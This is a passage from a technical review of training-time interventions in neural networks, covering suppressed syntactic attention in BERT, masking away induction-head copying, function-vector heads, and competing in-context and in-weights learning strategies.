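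When syntactic attention was suppressed only briefly, it formed readily afterward, which is the opposite of what we would expect if there were a critical period. After long suppression, it did not jump. The critical period may have passed by then, or the jump may have come after the measurements ended.

### Class-selective neurons in image networks

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) had already used this kind of penalty on image classifiers, where some neurons respond mainly to one class of image. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, they asked whether networks need to learn such neurons, which ablating them after training cannot show.

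They measured a neuron's selectivity by comparing its average activation for its favorite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average for all the others, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

This index is 0 for a neuron with no preference and 1 for a neuron that responds to a single class. They subtracted $\alpha$ times the network's average index from the loss, so a negative $\alpha$ suppresses selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ promotes it. The BERT experiment uses the opposite sign convention.

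In an 18-layer network, moderate suppression cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%, averaged over 20 seeds. In another network, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20 with a drop of roughly 2% in accuracy. Promoting selectivity lowered accuracy. They concluded that image networks learn more class selectivity than they need.

They also checked whether the networks had kept their class-selective signals but spread each one over many neurons, which would avoid the penalty because no single neuron would look selective. They searched for the weighted combination of neurons with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, though hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers.

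Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) later trained a 50-layer network for 90 epochs, or passes through the data, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose steeply during the first epoch, then fell over the next few. A strong penalty on selectivity in these layers from the start of training lowered accuracy throughout, but the same penalty made little difference if it began after the first epoch or later. Promoting selectivity during the first four epochs also harmed the network.

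Ranadive and colleagues interpret the neurons found in finished networks as leftovers from an early stage in which they were needed. If so, post-hoc ablation would miss their contribution. But when the penalty stopped after a few epochs, the network slowly recovered from the early suppression over more than 20 further epochs. The damage also depended on the strength of the penalty, and was large at $\alpha=-20$ but almost absent at $\alpha=-1$. A very strong extra term in the loss might disrupt a newly initialised network whatever it penalises. Penalising some unrelated property with similar strength would test this.

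The timing was different in BERT, where brief early suppression was harmless but lasting suppression was harmful. Chen and colleagues lifted their penalty partway through training but reported no runs in which they introduced it partway through. Introducing it after the capabilities onset would show whether BERT needs syntactic attention only to acquire grammar or also to keep it.

### The argument for necessity

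Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability to develop. The argument needs four premises:

1. The penalty kept syntactic attention from forming.
2. Grammatical ability failed to develop under the penalty.
3. The penalty removed nothing else that grammar depends on.
4. Training lasted long enough for the model to find another route to grammar if one existed.

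The low UAS of the suppressed models suggests that syntactic attention did not form, but UAS is computed from the same attention weights that the penalty reduces. Şahin and colleagues' models evaded a comparable penalty on copying by attending one position further along. BERT could have evaded its penalty by spreading its attention to a neighbor over many heads, because the penalty for ten heads with a weight of 0.05 each is no higher than for one such head. However, successful evasion would have preserved grammatical ability, and BLiMP accuracy fell, so any evasion was only partial.

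The claim about grammar holds only in a weaker form, because the suppressed models stayed well above chance. The gap on BLiMP showed no sign of closing between 100,000 and 300,000 steps of training. This makes it less likely that the models slowly learn to compensate for the suppression, though the standard errors are large and the original plan was to train for a million steps.

The most doubtful premise is that the penalty removed only syntactic attention. A word's grammatical neighbors are often right next to it and are often the most useful words for predicting it. The penalty applies to attention between the word and these neighbors, whatever its purpose. In "builds ugly nests", it discourages both a head that links nouns to their adjectives and a head that always attends to the previous word. The suppressed models attended less to nearby words in general, so their poor grammar may partly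 reflect a loss of information about local word order.

A control run could separate these explanations by penalising attention between the same number of word pairs that are the same distances apart but not grammatically linked. If BLiMP accuracy fell as far in that run, the damage would have little to do with syntax. Chen and colleagues report no such control, though they acknowledge that their penalty may affect some related factor. They reply that the penalty targets syntactic structure as narrowly as possible, and that the capabilities onset always followed the structure onset, even when they shifted the structure onset by lifting the penalty at different times.

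The second reply does not rule out local attention as the cause, because lifting the penalty stops suppressing attention to nearby words and syntactic attention at the same time. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their claim to syntactic attention or something closely associated with it.

BLiMP can also be used to investigate this in another way. In "These patients do respect themselves", the words "patients" and "themselves" both depend on "respect" but aren't directly linked to each other. The penalty therefore leaves a head free to attend from "themselves" to "patients", the word that determines that the pronoun should be plural. A verb and its subject usually are directly linked. If the penalty harms grammar only by blocking attention between directly linked words, subject–verb agreement should suffer more than the agreement of pronouns like "themselves". If both suffer equally, the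 model has probably lost something more general.

### Evidence since 2025

Recent post-hoc experiments have given conflicting results about how much syntactic heads matter in trained models. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) compared interventions on specialised syntactic heads and on random heads. Intervening on the specialised heads had a significantly stronger effect on syntactic predictions on one of the paper's two measures, but not the other. Syntactic information remained available through other pathways when the most specialised heads were disrupted.

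*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) supports a larger role for syntactic attention. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, amplifying the output of three heads improved or maintained accuracy on BLiMP pairs with filler-gap dependencies, as in "What did she read?", where "what" is the object of the later verb "read". The effect extended to types of gap that the researchers had not used when analyzing the heads. This shows that a head *can* contribute to grammar, but not whether a model can learn grammar without such heads, which is what the penalty tests.

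Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) ran the closest replication of the BERT experiment in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*. They applied nearly the same penalty to a two-layer GPT-2, which predicts the next word and can attend only backwards, and trained it on 10 billion tokens. Without the penalty, UAS rose abruptly between 16 and 64 million tokens. With $\lambda=0.001$ it rose briefly and then sank almost to zero, and with $\lambda=0.01$ it hardly rose. From then on, BLiMP accuracy was highest without the penalty, lower with the weak penalty and lowest with the strong one.

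This extends the link between the penalty and grammar to another type of model and to two penalty strengths, although Aoyama and Wilcox appear to have trained only one model per setting. The order of events was less clear than in BERT. In their ordinary GPT-2 models, BLiMP accuracy was already rising at 4 million tokens, paused while syntactic attention formed, and then rose again, so at least some of what BLiMP measures developed before syntactic attention.

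Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in human reading times. People tend to take longer to read a word when a language model assigns it a lower probability, but this relationship is strongest early in the model's training and weakens later. They suspected that it weakens because specialised heads form. Ablating heads one at a time did not identify particular heads as the cause, because none of the correlations they found survived correction for the number of tests. But suppressing syntactic attention during training generally gave a closer match to reading times at the end of training.

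They take this as evidence that the phase change alters what the model learns afterwards. But the match to reading times normally declines as a model gets better at prediction, so a penalty that merely slowed learning could also have preserved it. Penalizing attention between equally close words with no grammatical link would help distinguish these explanations too, but their experiments do not include this control.

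## Suppressing copying in language models: is it needed for in-context learning?

A penalty on syntactic attention reduced BERT's grammatical ability. Olsson and colleagues proposed a broader role for induction heads, which they said might produce most in-context learning in large models. Exact copying can't produce the name of a capital city that isn't in the prompt, so their proposal relies on looser induction heads that also match similar tokens.

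Olsson and colleagues' main intervention on training was the smeared key, which gave one-layer models in-context learning and gave it to deeper models earlier. If induction heads were just one of several major contributors, only part of the improvement should have come earlier with them. The results fitted the stronger hypothesis that induction heads are the main contributor, but they concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain. Larger models might also use other mechanisms, or switch to them later in training.

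### Function-vector heads

In fully trained models, function-vector heads seem to matter more than induction heads for learning from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head outputs a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding this output to a run without examples can make the model perform the task.

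To score a head, they average its output over many prompts for one task, which gives $\bar a$. They then shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt $\tilde p$ no longer demonstrates the task, and put $\bar a$ in place of the head's output. The score is the increase in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap at all in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5 to 15% in the rest. But function-vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing a model's strongest induction heads is likely to remove some function-vector heads too.

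Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by removing only induction heads that were not also top function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

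These ablations show which heads a finished model uses. During training, however, many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head made the reverse change. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. If so, a model that never developed induction heads should struggle to learn from examples, even though a finished model can manage without them. Testing this prediction requires changing how the model is trained.

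### Taking repeated pairs out of the loss

Şahin and colleagues made such a change with the loss masking described earlier. They call it HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. They trained two one-billion-parameter models from the same random seed, one on the ordinary loss and one on the masked loss, which leaves out every token that completes a repeated pair.

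In the sentence "the old man and the old dog met the old man", with each word as one token, the second "old" is excluded from the loss because "the old" has already occurred. The third "old" and the second "man" are excluded because they also complete repeated pairs. The later uses of "the" still count, because "and the" and "met the" are new pairs that an induction head could not have predicted.

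The prediction of "dog" also counts toward the loss. An induction head at the second "old" would attend to "man" and incorrectly predict it. The masking removes only the positions where copying gives the right answer, so the remaining loss discourages copying.

A small calculation shows how strongly. Suppose the pair A B has occurred, A comes up again, and B follows with probability $p$. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives B, and let $w$ be the weight of a repeated pair in the loss. The part of the expected loss that depends on $q$ is

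$$-w\,p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at

$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

The best prediction is $p$ in the ordinary run, because $w=1$, but zero in the masked run, because $w=0$, however often B really follows. A model that fitted the masked loss perfectly would therefore never complete a repeated pair. The masked model did get worse at repeating natural text as training went on, which Şahin and colleagues also attribute to an incentive not to repeat.

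### How much copying was left

In their copying test, the model sees 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and must predict the 25th. At step 5,000, the masked model's accuracy was 13.3% and the ordinary model's was 93.7%. By the end of training the gap had narrowed, with the masked model's accuracy 66% below the ordinary model's. If the ordinary model stayed near 93.7%, the masked model must have finished at around 30%, so it probably learned a fair amount of copying in the last three quarters of training.

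The control run, which masked randomly chosen positions, ended at step 5,000 with a validation loss of 2.70. At that step the ordinary model's loss was 2.67 and the masked model's was 3.76. If repeated pairs account for the whole gap between the masked and ordinary models, and are as common in the validation text as in the training text, the masked model's loss on each pair was about 3.4 nats higher. It therefore gave the correct token roughly a thirtieth of the probability that the ordinary model did.

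Only one attention head still exceeded 80% on prefix matching, and its score rose gradually over about 1,800 steps instead of suddenly. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

Şahin and colleagues suspect that some matching survives because previous-token heads have other uses, such as assembling words from several tokens. They took the fourth layer's output from the ordinary model at step 5,000, when such heads exist, and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score in the later, still random layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads whose scores rose included two of the masked model's top three matching heads. The effect is small, but it suggests that the initial weights already favored certain heads.

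In the ordinary model, the tokens for "National" with and without a leading space have a cosine similarity of 0.84. Such near-copies still trained the model to copy, so a stricter run also masked pairs whose tokens had a similarity above 0.3 to those of an earlier pair. This removed 52.5% of all tokens from the loss, and random copying fell by 89%.

### Tasks whose answers are not in the prompt

To see how this affected in-context learning, Şahin and colleagues distinguished two kinds of task. In an extractive task, the answer is in the prompt. For example, the model must pick the first of three listed words. In an abstractive task, the model must produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. For example, it is shown Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing, and has to name the capital of Egypt. Each prompt contained five examples.

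The masked model did worse on nearly all the extractive tasks. When asked for the first of three words, it was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. The results on abstractive tasks were different.

Some abstractive tasks have few possible answers. For example, the task of naming the instrument a musician plays has only four. The right answer often appears in one of the examples, so a model can score well by repeating answers it has seen. The researchers therefore also tested with examples that never contained the target answer. The table shows percent accuracy for the models with a billion parameters, with the number of tasks in brackets. The last row gives the overall averages for a larger pair of models.

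| Tasks | Ordinary | Masked | Ordinary, target excluded | Masked, target excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as capitalizing a letter (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic, such as past tenses (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge, such as capitals (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation of single words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level classification (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
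| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| All, 2.8 billion parameters (34) | 23.0 | 25.2 | 18.4 | 30.3 |

Overall, the masked model did about as well as the ordinary one on standard prompts and better when the examples left out the target. In the larger pair of models, trained on 52.4 billion tokens, the masked model had the higher average on both kinds of prompt.

The timing also counts against a close link with induction. In two supplementary pairs of runs, the masked and ordinary models both stayed below 3% on the target-excluded prompts until step 3,000, and then improved together. The ordinary models had gone through their phase change, when copying rose suddenly, by about step 1,600, so they began to improve on these tasks only some 3 billion tokens later.

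Function-vector heads still formed in the masked model. Removing them harmed abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with high prefix-matching scores did, as Yin and Steinhardt had found in other models. These results are fairly direct evidence against at least the strong form of their speculation. A function-vector head may often start out as an induction head, but function-vector heads can evidently form without the usual set of strong induction heads forming first.

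### Avoiding answers already seen

The averages hide a large loss on the sentence-level tasks, in which the model labels the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story, or answers a commonsense question. On standard sentiment prompts, the masked model scored 17.4% and the ordinary model 64.6%. With the target excluded, the masked model did better, scoring 36.8% against the ordinary model's 2.7%. Şahin and colleagues attribute this reversal to the ordinary model's tendency to repeat labels from the examples, which is surely part of the explanation.

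The masked loss probably explains another part. When there are only two labels and no example may contain the target, all five examples carry the other label. A model that has learned not to complete a repeated pair can then find the right answer by elimination. At 2.8 billion parameters, the masked model scored 86.7% on sentiment in this setting, compared with 28.8% on standard prompts, as expected of a model that avoids whatever followed the same cue earlier.

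The stricter run supports the same conclusion. It scored 0.0% on sentiment and on commonsense questions, whether or not the examples contained the target. Words like "positive" and "negative" probably have similar embeddings, so the stricter rule would teach the model to avoid both once either had followed the cue.

The test favors a model that repeats labels when the prompts are standard, and one that avoids repeating them when the target is excluded. So the masked model's 7-point advantage with the target excluded should not count as a 7-point improvement in learning from examples.

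The linguistic and translation tasks are more informative, because their answers hardly ever recur among the examples and excluding the target makes almost no difference. The masked model got 78.2% of past tenses right, against 55.3% for the ordinary model, and 76.6% of plurals, against 63.9%. Avoiding earlier answers may help a little even here, since the ordinary model sometimes repeats one by mistake, but it is not enough to produce the past tense of a new verb. The masked model did worse than the ordinary model at writing a given word in capitals (59.0% against 78.2%), where something close to copying presumably helps.

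### Why the loss-based measure registers copying

The way Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and the sudden jump they observed. Yin and Steinhardt call their measure the token-loss difference. With the sign reversed, so that a larger value means a greater gain from context, it is $\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$.

A later token has more text before it, so it is more likely to complete a pair that has already occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that this is true of 10% of tokens at position 50 and 35% at position 500, and that copying lowers the loss on each such token by 1 nat. Learning to copy then reduces $L_{50}$ by 0.10 and $L_{500}$ by 0.35, so $\Delta$ rises by 0.25. That is about the size of the jump in the phase change, and a model can produce it without being able to learn a task from examples.

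Şahin and colleagues tested this by recomputing the measure on passages where induction could predict neither token. The ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and its curve was statistically indistinguishable from the masked model's. Across all passages, the ordinary model's difference jumped as usual while the masked model's got worse. In the supplementary runs, the masked model's difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then turned negative. Avoidance would produce this pattern, because giving repeated pairs too little probability raises a model's loss more often at position 500 than at position 50.

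Ablating heads in fully trained models gives a similar but less clear result. In models above 345 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, the opposite of the pattern for few-shot accuracy. The gap narrowed as the models got larger. Olsson and colleagues had acknowledged that their measure does not isolate specific behaviors.

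### How much the masked runs can support

The main comparison uses only one random seed per condition. The margins of error of about half a point on the overall averages account for the choice of test items but not for variation between training runs, so the difference between 19.5% and 20.6% could easily reverse with another seed. Two supplementary pairs of runs support the broader pattern, with eight and nine heads exceeding 80% on prefix matching in the ordinary runs, compared with one and two in the masked runs. Both supplementary pairs used different hardware and a different number format from the main runs, and stopped at 18,000 steps.

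Many of the accuracies are also very low. Neither billion-parameter model got more than 3% of antonyms right, and on translation the ordinary model averaged 4.3% and the masked model 6.1%. If a model can hardly do a task, masking cannot lower its accuracy much. Accuracy on most tasks did improve when the prompt contained five examples instead of one, so the scores reflect some learning from context as well as stored knowledge. Tasks that only larger models can do might depend on induction in ways these runs would not show.

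The run with random masking also ended too soon to provide a comparison for abstractive accuracy at the end of training, and the stricter masking had no matched control. The model trained with stricter masking averaged 10.9% on standard prompts and 12.8% with the target excluded, both lower than the ordinary model. The cause could be the further loss of copying, the removal of over half the training signal, or the wider avoidance that the masking taught. Although this model could hardly copy random tokens, it still named 29.1% of capitals correctly, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model.

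These results make it unlikely that abstractive learning, at the modest level these models reach, needs the abrupt phase change or a large set of strong induction heads. It may still need *some* induction, since the masked models kept a few matching heads and part of their copying ability. The penalties and head resets that targeted induction more directly did not eliminate copying either.

### Adding copying to the training data

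If induction helps models learn from examples, extra practice at copying might help too. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using three seeds for each setting. They inserted snippets into the training text, each with 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. Other runs used snippets that repeated the tokens in reverse order, or a mixture of both kinds.

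At the start of training, each natural text had a 50% chance of being preceded by a snippet, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end. Models of the same size received the same number of updates, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

The extra practice did not help consistently. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best billion-parameter model trained with snippets averaged 24.3%, compared with 24.2% for natural text alone. On 19 small tasks of the kind Şahin and colleagues used, the settings performed similarly at the two smaller sizes, but natural text alone was clearly better at a billion parameters. Natural text alone also gave lower perplexity at every size, with 14.1 against 14.9 in the largest models.

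Sabry and Belz say that the snippets reliably increased induction, but their measurements at a billion parameters don't fit that claim. At that size, the model trained on natural text alone formed induction heads in earlier layers, with higher early peaks, and had 12 heads with a positive copying score, compared with 6 in the model trained with forward snippets. The result at this size therefore can't show that more induction doesn't help. It may show only that the snippets were less useful than the text they replaced.

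They also removed the strongest induction heads in each layer of the finished models. In the smallest models, this lowered the score on the small tasks by 22.6% after training on natural text alone and by 4.9% after training with forward snippets. At a billion parameters, the drops were 19.5% and 14.5%. They conclude that extra training on copying spreads the function over redundant heads, whereas natural text produces a few heads that the model depends on. The redundant heads that Singh and colleagues found show how this could happen, but the measurements are noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest model trained on natural text raised its score by 17%.

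Unlike Yin and Steinhardt, Sabry and Belz did not set function-vector heads aside before removing induction heads. Their tasks also include extractive ones, such as choosing a word from a list. The score could therefore drop even if induction contributes little to abstractive tasks.

### Reweighting tokens by their effect on each head

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) both strengthened and weakened the training signal in one experiment. Their 3-million-parameter model has two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. They chose which tokens to reweight by measuring a normally trained model, whereas Şahin and colleagues applied a fixed rule to the text.

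The measured quantity is the susceptibility of a head $C$ to a token $y$ in a context $x$, which estimates how the head would respond if that token counted for more in training:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\right]$$

The covariance is over small random variations around the trained weights. $\phi_C$ is the rise in the average loss when only head $C$'s weights vary, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token, and $L$ is the average loss. The susceptibility is negative if variations that raise $\phi_C$ also tend to raise the token's loss more than they raise the average loss.

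So each token gets 16 numbers, one per head. Wang and Murfet looked for the directions in which these numbers vary most across tokens. Tokens that complete a repeated pattern have strongly negative values along the second direction, which separates them from most other tokens. This direction also separates the heads of the induction circuit from the rest of the model.

They then trained new models in which a token's weight in the loss depended on its value along this direction. Tokens with values above 0 kept a weight of 1, those with values below −2 got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the run, and the weight changed linearly between −2 and 0. They ran each setting with four seeds.

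With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of 2 or 4, they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, compared with one or two in ordinary models. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. These results, from sixteen runs at four strengths, are good evidence that repeated patterns in the data cause the circuit to form, at least in a network this small.

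The intervention was not perfectly selective, because suppressing repeated patterns also changed how the heads responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. Computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, and it required a model that already had the circuit. Wang and Murfet did not test whether their models could learn tasks from examples, so their result is about what makes induction heads form and does not establish what the heads are needed for.

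Their graded weights suggest a way to address the avoidance problem. In the formula for $q$ above, if B follows half the time ($p=0.5$), a weight of 4 makes the best prediction 80%, which is too confident. That may be one reason the models with heavier weights predicted ordinary text worse than those with a weight of 1. A weight of 0 makes the best prediction 0%, which is too low even for a model that ignores the earlier pair.

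If B follows A only 1% of the time when the pair is new, a weight of about 0.01 would keep the best prediction at 1% after the pair has occurred. The model would then gain nothing from copying B or avoiding it. The right weight differs from pair to pair, so a single value could only approximate this. Still, repeating the billion-parameter experiment with a small positive weight would help show how much of the masked model's advantage on target-excluded prompts came from avoiding answers it had already seen.

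## Circuits that compete and share parts

The circuits in a network all train on the same loss, so the growth of one can change how another develops. Two circuits compete when the success of one reduces the training signal for the other, and cooperate when one develops parts that the other can use. The two parts of the additive example competed, and Chen and colleagues suspected that syntactic attention competes with another strategy in BERT.

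Two circuits can compete and share parts at the same time, which makes masked runs harder to interpret. Suppose one circuit computes the product $abc$ and a competing circuit computes $dbc$. Holding $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 0 removes the first circuit, but it also keeps the second circuit's output at 0 and stops $d$ from learning. The second circuit would then seem to depend on the first, although it needs only the shared parts $b$ and $c$. Holding only $a$ at 0 leaves the second circuit intact, but $b$ and $c$ lose the training signal they would have received through $a$, so the second circuit may form later than usual.

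Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied two strategies of this kind in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. "Coopetition" is a game theory term for cooperating and competing at the same time.

### A task with two solutions

The two-layer network and the image-labelling task are much like those in the 2024 clamping experiments, except that the labels there changed from sequence to sequence. Here each of 12,800 character classes has 20 images and its own permanent label, so the network can either copy the answer from the sequence by induction, as before, or learn which label goes with each class.

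Both strategies give the same answer on the training sequences, so Singh and colleagues built four evaluation sets to tell them apart. In the examples below, the permanent labels of classes X, Y and Z are 24, 25 and 26.

| Evaluation set | Example | Correct answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | X 0 Y 1 X | 0 | New labels make stored associations useless |
| In-weights | X 24 Y 25 Z | 26 | The answer is not in the sequence |
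| Hybrid | X 26 Y 25 Z | 26 | The answer is in the sequence, but next to the wrong image |
| Flip | X 25 Y 24 X | 25 | Induction gives 25, stored associations give 24 |

For every set except the in-weights one, they compared only the scores of the two labels in the sequence, so guessing gives 50%. On the flip set, 100% means the network relies entirely on the pairings in the sequence, and 0% means it relies on the pairings from training.

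### In-context learning appears and disappears

In-context learning came first. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network did better than chance on both the in-context and hybrid sets. Flip accuracy peaked early in this period, then fell below 50% and eventually to 0. By the end of training, in-context learning was gone and accuracy on the hybrid set was 98.7%. Other random seeds changed the timing but not the pattern.

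The network could use a stored association only if the right label was somewhere in the sequence. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. The network had not simply memorised the labels, because even in a run 16 times as long, its accuracy on the in-weights set was only 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all the labels.

The second-layer heads carry out this strategy by attending from the third image to the label that belonged to its class in training, regardless of which image that label now follows, and copying that label to the output. A one-layer network can learn to do this too, but in the two-layer network the strategy depends heavily on the first layer. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys cut accuracy on the hybrid set from 98.7% to 57.5%, and removing its contribution to the values cut accuracy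 to 59.3%. Removing its contribution to the queries left accuracy at 95.4%. An induction circuit also uses the first layer for its keys and values, which suggested that the two strategies might share parts.

### Swapping layers between checkpoints

To find out which layer changed, Singh and colleagues combined layers from different checkpoints of one ordinary run, without further training. They first gave every checkpoint the second layer and output matrix from the end of training. Checkpoints from after the initial plateau behaved almost as they had before the swap. They then fixed the embeddings and first layer at one checkpoint and took the rest from later ones. Behavior hardly changed from that checkpoint onward.

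The first layer therefore accounts for the switch. Its heads attend from each label to the image before it while in-context learning dominates, and later from each label to itself. The second-layer induction heads stay much the same and become part of the hybrid strategy.

All the layers come from the same run, so these swaps should largely avoid the mismatch between seeds that Singh and colleagues found in 2024. But the swaps show only where the change happened. Testing whether the hybrid strategy had helped in-context learning emerge required new training runs.

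### Training without the other strategy

Since the strategies share the second layer, Singh and colleagues removed one strategy at a time by changing the training data. In one dataset, they assigned labels to classes at random for each sequence, so only in-context learning could work. A network trained on this data from scratch stayed on a long plateau, although in-context learning had emerged quickly on the ordinary data. In-context learning was apparently easier to learn when another strategy could also solve the task.

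They then fixed the second layer and output matrix at their final values from the ordinary run and trained the rest of the network on the random-label data. In-context learning now emerged quickly, even though the fixed layer came from a network that had switched to the hybrid strategy.

However, that layer had also been part of the earlier in-context circuit and may have kept something from it. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues trained another network only on sequences like those in the hybrid set, where in-context learning doesn't work. They took second layers from various checkpoints of this run, froze them, and again trained the remaining weights on random-label data. Second layers from checkpoints between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences allowed in-context learning to form, but those from early and late checkpoints did not help.

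This is better evidence for cooperation, because the fixed layers had developed without any in-context learning. It also complicates the previous result, because the final second layer of the ordinary run could still support in-context learning, but late second layers from the hybrid-only run could not. The ordinary run's layer probably stayed reusable partly because in-context learning had shaped it, or because its training data still rewarded that strategy.

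The cooperation probably occurs because the hybrid strategy can start without a previous-token head, as the one-layer network shows. The second layer can therefore begin learning to copy labels before the first layer can support induction.

Singh and colleagues also continued training checkpoints from the hybrid-only run on the ordinary data, with all weights free to change. In-context learning appeared and then faded as usual when they started from early checkpoints, but it never appeared when they started from later ones. The strategies compete here because once the hybrid strategy solves the task, there is little error left for in-context learning to reduce.

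### Masking the in-context circuit

Singh and colleagues also masked part of the in-context circuit throughout two training runs on the ordinary data. In one run, they prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token. In-context learning never emerged, but the hybrid strategy developed almost as usual. The network can therefore develop the hybrid strategy without first learning in context.

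This mask is informative because only one of the strategies uses previous-token attention. No mask isolates the hybrid strategy as cleanly. Its second-layer heads are also used for in-context learning, and masking its first-layer part would probably not stop the strategy, which can work in a single layer.

The other run tested whether in-context learning appears only because certain heads happen to start out close to an induction circuit. In the ordinary run, heads 1, 4 and 7 of the first layer supplied the previous-token attention, and removing them from checkpoints near the peak of in-context learning reduced it to chance. Singh and colleagues trained the network again from the same initial weights, with these three heads switched off throughout. In-context learning still emerged, presumably because other heads compensated, but it appeared slightly later than before and faded a little more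 slowly.

### A minimal model

Singh and colleagues summarise these dynamics in a model that extends the product model from their 2024 paper. It uses four vectors, but single numbers with targets of 1 are enough to show how it works:

$$L = \big[(1-abc)^2+\mu\big]\,(1-dbc)^2+\kappa\,a^2d^2$$

Here $abc$ is the in-context circuit and $dbc$ is the hybrid one. The shared factors $b$ and $c$ represent the second layer, while $a$ and $d$ represent the two things the first layer can do. The error terms multiply, so completing either circuit removes most of the loss. If the constant $\mu$ is positive, only the hybrid circuit can bring the loss to 0. The last term penalises the network for having both $a$ and $d$.

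The cooperation shows up in the learning of $b$. While all four numbers are small,

$$\frac{db}{dt} \approx 2c\,\big[a+(1+\mu)\,d\big]$$

Both circuits contribute to this signal. If $a$ and $d$ are equal, $b$ learns about twice as fast as it would with $d$ held at 0.

The circuits compete for two reasons. First, the gradient for $d$ contains the factor $(1-abc)^2+\mu$. With $\mu=0.1$, this factor falls from about 1.1 to 0.1 as the in-context circuit forms, which weakens the signal for $d$ to a tenth or less of what it would otherwise be. Second, the last term directly penalizes each of $a$ and $d$ when the other is large.

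Once $b$ and $c$ have reached 1, the state $a=1$, $d=0$ still has a loss of 0.1, so $d$ keeps growing slowly. As $d$ grows, the $\kappa$ term pushes $a$ back down, and the network ends at $a=0$, $d=1$, where the loss is 0. If $\mu=0$, the loss is already 0 when $a=1$ and $d=0$, so in-context learning stays.

In the simulations, $a$, $b$ and $c$ have 20 entries each and $d$ has 160, which makes $d$ slower to learn. Singh and colleagues chose these sizes and the penalty to represent what they had observed, so the rise and fall of in-context learning is weak evidence for the model. A small, unexpected effect in the simulations is stronger evidence. The hybrid circuit briefly gets worse just as the in-context circuit nears completion, and when they went back to the transformer, they found a similar setback in its loss on hybrid sequences.

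The case $\mu=0$ led to another test. An induction head has to match the third image to a different image of the same class, which may put in-context learning at a disadvantage in the long run. Singh and colleagues removed this difficulty by using exactly the same image in both places, and in-context learning then persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer with MLP layers, although in the ordinary setup that larger model had not completely lost it by the end of training either.

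In-context learning emerged in two-layer networks without MLP layers only when they had learned position embeddings. In one setting with MLP layers, it disappeared and then came back, so it is hard to say which strategy such a network would end up using.

### Other races between strategies

Which parts the strategies share depends on the task. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The network can either estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself or identify which training chain produced the sequence and retrieve that chain's probabilities from its weights. In their most accurate forms, both strategies use first-layer attention to the previous state and differ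 in the second layer, whereas Singh and colleagues found the reverse.

When trained on few chains, the network memorizes them. Above a certain number, a circuit that generalizes to new chains forms first, at a time that doesn't depend on the number of chains. Gibson and colleagues attribute this boundary to a race between the memorizing and generalizing circuits. In an intermediate range, the network generalizes for a while and then switches to memorizing. They estimate that the generalizing phase lengthens as $(K_2-K)^{-2}$ as the number of chains $K$ approaches a second threshold $K_2$, beyond which they expect generalization to last.

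In-context learning sometimes disappears during training, but it can also replace an earlier strategy. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that a model trained to fit sine curves relied first on its weights and later on the context.

### Separating the circuits after training

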